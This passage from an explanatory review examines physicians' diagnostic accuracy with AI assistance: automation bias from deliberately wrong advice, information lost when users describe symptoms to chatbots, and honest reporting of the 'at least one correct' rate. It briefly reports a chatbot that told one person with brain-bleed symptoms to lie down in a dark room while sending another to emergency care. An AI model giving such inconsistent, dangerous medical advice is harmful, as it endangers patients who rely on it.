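Physicians who saw PULSE's output from the start disagreed with it more. Each was right in 3 to 14 cases that PULSE got wrong, and wrong in 6 to 20 that it got right. Their greater disagreement is surprising because an early suggestion might be harder to ignore, as Everett and colleagues argue, citing a study of radiologists.

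The comparison by Huang and colleagues cannot settle the question because they did not assign physicians to the two groups at random, and six people with different training could vary this much for other reasons. The randomized evidence from Everett and colleagues slightly favours showing the AI's answer first. Clinicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but overall scores did not differ significantly.

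As with the councils of models that diagnosed eye diseases, asking the physician for her diagnosis before she works with the AI lets researchers record what she would have said without help.

### When the advice is wrong

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience, each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. For each case, they made one diagnosis from the admission record, a second after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

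Scores rose after the physicians saw the list but did not rise significantly again after they read the reasoning. Junior physicians and senior physicians from other specialties improved, while blood specialists did not improve significantly. The other two groups scored well below the specialists before seeing the list. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant, though with seven physicians per group, only a large difference would have been significant.

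When o1's list did not include the right disease, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes this as the model misleading physicians, but the analysis does not separate answers that got worse from those that failed to improve. Such a list gives a physician no correct diagnosis to adopt, so her answer would probably not improve even if she ignored it.

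*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tests the harm more directly, in a randomized trial where some of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered the model's normal recommendations, and the other half were offered advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice.

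The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with normal advice and in 76.1% in the group with planted errors. Unlike the reasoning scores, these figures are shares of cases, so they measure physician-assisted accuracy. The 76.1% is an average over cases with good advice and cases with bad advice. If the group with planted errors did as well as the other group on its three unaltered cases, it was right in about 62% of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

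That estimate assumes that the two sets of cases were equally difficult and that physicians completed equal numbers of each. It suggests that training helped many physicians resist the errors but left a large share vulnerable to them. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

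Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

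| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they still misread more than half of these mammograms. The researchers chose to make 30% of the suggestions wrong, so these results do not show how many mistakes a real system would cause in a clinic.

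### When the user has to describe the case

In most of these experiments, the AI received a complete written case. In ordinary use, someone has to describe the patient's problem to the system, and correct answers can also be lost at that step.

In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents listed up to three possible diagnoses for each brain scan. They used a normal internet search for half of the scans and GPT-4, through the search engine Perplexity, for the other half. The AI was not given the scans, so the residents had to describe them in words. The right disease was on their lists in 61.4% of readings with AI and 46.5% without it.

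In 113 of the AI-assisted readings, the researchers could compare the AI's responses with the residents' lists.

| | Right disease on the resident's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| AI mentioned it | 60 | 13 |
| AI did not mention it | 10 | 30 |

The residents kept 60 of the AI's 73 correct suggestions (82%). They had to be selective, because the AI named an average of 7.6 diseases per case and they could list only three. The ten diseases they found without the AI probably came from other internet searches.

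The right disease appeared in the AI's responses or on the resident's list in 83 readings (73.5%). The residents never answered without help, and the AI's 73 successes depended on what the residents told it, so this figure is not an at-least-one-correct rate for two separate agents. In 9.2% of cases, a resident gave the AI inaccurate information, such as the wrong location for a lesion, and a better description might have produced the right diagnosis.

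*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured the loss at both steps. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in two written scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed and name the medical conditions that explained their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

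Four physicians separately listed the conditions that could be relevant to each scenario. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition from their combined lists. The researchers applied this rule to the model's answer when it received the whole scenario, to everything the model suggested during the conversation, and to the participant's final answer.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
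|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's suggestions during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working alone and 68.6% in conversation with participants. This first drop, of 26 points, occurred before participants had to choose anything. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models made mistakes too. Two people sent similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to get emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

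The second drop, of at least 34 points, came from answers that the model had suggested but the participant did not report. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were relevant, so picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

Participants who did not use a chatbot were significantly more likely to name a relevant condition. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right level of care. Bean and colleagues focused on common conditions, which people may already recognize or find easily on a health website, so the results could differ for rare diseases.

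These participants were not physicians, and a physician would be better at describing symptoms and recognizing a correct diagnosis. The residents in the brain-scan study, for instance, kept most of the AI's correct suggestions. But the study of non-physicians shows that final accuracy can be below 35% even when the model alone scores near 95% and the right answer appears in about two thirds of the conversations.

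Bean and colleagues also tested whether a cheaper experiment, in which a language model played the patient, would have predicted this result. The simulated patients consulted the same three chatbots and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They also did poorly on different scenarios than the real participants.

### Better than before, but behind the AI

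The experiments with physicians support two conclusions that can seem to conflict but don't. The table gives each study's scores for physicians without AI, physicians with AI, and AI alone. The studies score different things, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Model | What the score measures | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
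| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | Reasoning (average) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 through Perplexity | Right disease on the list | 46.5% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, AI second | PULSE | Right first diagnosis | 34.6% | 47.6% to 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout in CORA | Right answer | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

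In every row, physicians scored higher with AI than without it, though the difference in the first row could be due to chance. A hospital that wants to know whether the tool helps its physicians should look at this comparison. By this measure, AI assistance often works, especially for people with less experience of the diseases in question.

In every row, the AI also scored higher than the physicians who used it, although the difference was not statistically significant in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. According to the magazine, one reason is that people distrust algorithms, highly trained experts most of all. Such distrust might explain why physicians did not use the 61 correct answers from CORA.

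An AI used without a physician would not necessarily match its score in the AI-alone column. The high scores there come mostly from complete case descriptions, in which someone had already examined the patient, decided what to record, and written down the history, examination and test results. In the brain-scan study, a resident described each scan to the AI, so the 64.6% is not a score for the AI working alone. That score also counts the AI as correct if the right disease appears anywhere among its suggestions, while the residents could list only three.

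In the CORA experiment, the physicians also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, keeping 31 correct answers that they would have lost by always following the AI. But they rejected correct advice more than 31 times, and they would need stronger reasons to overrule a more accurate AI.

Newer models could therefore change these results in either direction, and most of the models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a hospital can run it on its own computers, which protects patients' data. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of skin questions correctly, but no physician worked with that version.

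Studies of the strongest recent models have mostly compared them with physicians instead of having the two work together. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a specialized clinical system on simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. Each model questioned the simulated patients in all 150 cases, while each physician handled only some of them. Because the physicians and AI systems worked separately, the results can be used to calculate how often at least one was correct, but not how accurate physicians are with AI assistance.

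Some newer trials have physicians use AI. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) enrolled practising physicians in January 2026 and randomly divided them into groups to test a model built for rare diseases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice system that makes suggestions while the physician is questioning a simulated patient. She can act on a suggestion by asking another question, which a finished written case does not allow.

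Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret because researchers aren't given the correct diagnoses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that supported patients' visits to specialists. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which visits had involved PreA, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply copy the AI's assessments. The same result would appear if the physicians had overlooked its correct suggestions.

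## How to report the measure so that it informs

A study can report the at-least-one-correct rate without misleading readers if it explains what the rate is for and gives a few other figures beside it. Researchers can calculate most of these figures from answers they have already graded.

### What the rate is good for

The rate is the highest accuracy that any method can reach by picking one of the answers already given. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, calculated it for nine models on 2,005 cancer care decisions, mostly about treatment and next steps rather than diagnosis. The best model was right on 34.2% of the decisions and at least one model was right on 57.9%, so even a perfect choice among the nine models' answers would be wrong on 42.1%.

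Zhang and colleagues also show how the ceiling rose as they added models. The second model added 11.2 percentage points and the third added 5.3, but the other six together added only 7.2. They conclude that more models from the same families cannot exceed the ceiling. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the models never discussed the questions with each other.

The rate can also show whether a better method of choosing between answers is worth building. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compared a language model with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on the records of 300 patients. Both were right for 196 patients, only XGBoost for 51, only the language model for nine, and neither for 44. Perfect choices would raise accuracy from XGBoost's 82.3% to 85.3%, a gain of nine patients. A selector would improve on XGBoost only if it chose correctly for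 more than 51 (85%) of the 60 patients for whom just one of the two was right. A simple rule based on confidence gained nothing. With so little to gain, using XGBoost alone seems as reasonable as developing more sophisticated selectors, which the paper suggests.

Selecting among the systems' answers could help more in the simulated primary-care consultations of *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. The specialized system, Doctorina, gave a wrong first diagnosis in 27 of 150 cases, and at least one of the four general models was right in 19 of those. All five systems were right in 70 cases and all were wrong in eight. In the other 72, the systems were split, and Doctorina was right in 53. A selector that chose a correct diagnosis in 60 of those 72 cases would correctly diagnose seven more patients than Doctorina alone.

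A third use is to find the cases every agent misses. Either the agents share a weakness or something is wrong with the reference answer. In the cancer study, all nine models missed the same 35.7% of the questions based on treatment guidelines and the same 66.4% of those based on published reports of colorectal cancer. The reference answer for the second group was the treatment the patient received, and journals tend to publish unusual treatments. A model that recommended the standard treatment could therefore count as wrong.

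Zhang and colleagues had two oncologists review the reference answers to 80 of the 845 questions that every model missed. The reviewers could trace 95% of the guideline answers to the guideline. But only three of the 80 questions came from the colorectal reports, which supplied a third of the 845.

### Figures to report beside it

| Figure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Best single agent, chosen on separate cases | A clinic could simply use this agent, but would have to pick it before knowing the answers |
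| Guessing baseline | Extra answers raise the rate even if they contain no information |
| One agent given the same number of attempts | Asking the best agent again may help as much as asking a different one |
| Majority vote | A clinic can use it without knowing the reference diagnosis |
| Split-case share | A choice among the agents' answers matters only in these cases |
| Chooser's success on split cases | A low score means that the team had correct answers and did not use them |
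| Correct answers abandoned | An overall improvement can hide new mistakes |
| Number of wrong candidates shown | A correct answer is harder to pick out among many wrong ones |
| Measured team accuracy | This is how often the final diagnosis was right |

The geometry experiments by Cakiroglu and colleagues illustrate why the best agent should be picked on different cases from those used for scoring. The best of five policies appeared to beat a random mixture of all five by 1.5 percentage points of average coverage when they picked it on the test problems, but the lead disappeared when they picked it on other problems. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend a similar comparison for systems that combine images, text and other data. They say such systems must improve on the best single type of test.

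For a fair comparison, a majority vote across agents also needs to be compared with the same number of answers from the best single agent. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared nine answers pooled from all five policies with nine from the best policy. The pooled vote scored 1.1 points higher on one set of problems, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.5 points lower on another.

The split-case share and the chooser's success rate on those cases are most informative when reported together. Three of the routers that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested chose correctly on 48.2%, 50.0% and 58.9% of the split problems. Only the third exceeded the 51.8% needed to beat the best policy, and its overall gain of 1.7 points could be due to chance. With both figures, readers can tell whether a router helped little because few problems were split or because it chose poorly on the many that were.

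The number of wrong candidates can matter even when the right answer is always present. In *ROUNDS* (2026), an AI model called Sonnet gave a final diagnosis in 50 cases after receiving five opinions on each. It was right in 62% of cases when four of the five opinions were wrong, 68% when three were, 88% when two were and 96% when only one was. The at-least-one-correct rate of the opinions was 100% in all four conditions, so reporting only that rate would not show the effect. Physicians may respond differently from a model.

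Reports should give gains and losses separately. Misaghi and colleagues report that their councils of models had a net gain of 4.4 to 9.8 points in coverage of correct cases over individual members, but readers cannot tell from this net figure how many correct diagnoses the councils lost.

### An invented study of 200 cases

Suppose two models and a physician each diagnose 200 cases by choosing from ten diseases. The physician then sees both models' answers and makes a final diagnosis. A dash marks a wrong answer.

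| Model 1 | Model 2 | Physician alone | Cases | Physician right after seeing the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 84 | 83 |
| right | right | – | 36 | 25 |
| right | – | right | 14 | 12 |
| right | – | – | 12 | 4 |
| – | right | right | 10 | 8 |
| – | right | – | 8 | 2 |
| – | – | right | 12 | 7 |
| – | – | – | 24 | 1 |
| **146** | **138** | **120** | **200** | **142** |

Everything in a full report follows from these eight rows except two figures, which need extra data. The researchers picked Model 1 as the best single agent because it had done best on 50 earlier cases, and they ran it three times on each of the 200 cases to see what repeated attempts would add. The single-agent scores use its first attempt on each case.

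| Figure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 120 of 200 | 60.0% |
| Model 2 alone | 138 of 200 | 69.0% |
| Model 1 alone (best single agent) | 146 of 200 | 73.0% |
| Majority vote of the three | 144 of 200 | 72.0% |
| **At least one of the three right** | **176 of 200** | **88.0%** |
| Same, if Model 2 and the physician had guessed | about 156 of 200 | 78.1% |
| Model 1 right in at least one of three attempts | 158 of 200 | 79.0% |
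| Split cases | 92 of 200 | 46.0% |
| Physician's final answer right in split cases | 58 of 92 | 63.0% |
| Physician's own correct answers abandoned | 10 of 120 | 8.3% |
| Physician wrong at first, a model right, final answer wrong | 25 of 56 | 44.6% |
| Wrong answers among those the models showed | 116 of 400 | 29.0% |
| **Physician after seeing the models** | **142 of 200** | **71.0%** |

The guessing baseline is about ten cases, because at least one of two random guessers would be right in 19% of the 54 cases that Model 1 missed. Three attempts by Model 1 add 12 cases to its first-attempt score, while Model 2 and the physician add 30. Neither luck nor repetition therefore explains the full gain from using different agents.

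The models helped this physician, who corrected 32 wrong answers and abandoned ten right ones, but she still scored slightly below Model 1. To match it, she would have needed 62 correct choices in the split cases instead of 58. The first table also suggests where to look for improvement. In 11 of the 36 cases where both models were right and she was initially wrong, she rejected the correct answer.

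An abstract could honestly carry this sentence:

> The physician diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without the models' answers and 71% with them. The better model alone diagnosed 73% correctly. At least one of the three (the physician and the two models) was right in 88% of cases, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing among their answers.

It could not honestly carry this one:

> Collaboration between a physician and two AI models achieved a diagnostic accuracy of 88%.

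Nobody in the study made 176 correct diagnoses, which is the number the 88% represents. If the researchers had stopped before showing the physician the models' answers, the 88% would be the same, but they would have no physician-assisted accuracy to report. In that case, they should state in the abstract that they did not measure it.

### A trial that measures both

The invented study follows a design that real trials could use:

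1. Before the trial, the researchers fix the model versions, the number of attempts and the rules for grading. They pick the best single agent on separate cases.
2. Each model diagnoses every case without seeing anyone else's answer.
3. The physician diagnoses the same cases with her usual resources and submits answers that she cannot change.
4. She then sees the models' answers and submits a final diagnosis for each case.
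5. Graders compare all the answers with the reference diagnosis, without knowing who gave each answer or when.

The second and third steps give the ceiling, and the fourth gives the accuracy the agents achieved on the same cases. The researchers can then identify each case in which the agents lost a correct answer.

To measure how many corrections come simply from looking at a case twice, researchers could randomly select some cases for the physician to reconsider without AI. Answering first may affect how she treats the AI's advice, so a separate random group of physicians could see the advice from the start. Their results would provide another measure of physician-assisted accuracy, but researchers couldn't calculate a ceiling from them because these physicians would never answer alone.

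When a study includes several physicians, researchers should calculate the at-least-one-correct rate separately for each physician together with the models, then average the results. If they counted a case as a success whenever any of 20 physicians was right, the rate would be close to 100% for reasons that have little to do with AI.

The trial also needs enough split cases. With 92 of them, the invented physician's 63% success rate has a margin of error of about ten points. That range includes the 67% she needed to match Model 1, so 92 cases are too few to tell which of them is more accurate. Halving the margin would take about four times as many cases.

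### What reporting guidelines require

For randomized trials of AI, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard reporting checklist (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Authors must identify the intended users, specify the AI's output and explain how that output contributed to decisions. According to the explanatory text, they should also give similar detail about the information the comparison group used, where relevant, and report any departure from the planned way of making decisions. Another item requires them to report an analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they did not do one.

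DECIDE-AI is for early, small-scale studies in which AI affects the care of real patients. It asks authors to describe how users reached the final decision and who made it. Authors must also report how far users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice and, where applicable, when the AI changed their minds. These records would help readers count the correct answers that users adopted or abandoned. But DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional and does not require users to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

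STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, including those in which no physician uses the AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who study images of the teeth and jaws, summarizes STARD-AI's additions to the older STARD checklist as covering data origin and labelling, algorithm development, testing on outside data, fairness and transparency. The summary does not mention a physician's final decision or a rule for combining several agents' answers.

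The CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI checklists have no item on the at-least-one-correct rate, and Barioni and colleagues do not describe one in STARD-AI. The standard trial checklist requires authors to define their outcomes, so authors who used the rate as a trial outcome would have to explain how they counted a success, but they would not have to report the majority vote, the split cases or the guessing baseline.

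Many researchers also leave out what the guidelines already require. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Only nine cited the guideline. Counting only reports that answered every part of an item, 33.8% described how people interacted with the AI and 36.5% covered its errors. The problem extends beyond randomized trials. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that most emphasize accuracy on a task, while fewer assess how clinicians oversee the agents or how the agents affect clinicians' work.

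Ko and colleagues recommend a version of the guideline for generative AI, because CONSORT-AI does not require authors to report the instructions given to a model or the settings used to run it. That version could also require them to state how many answers each agent gave, how many of those answers the physician saw, and who chose the final diagnosis.
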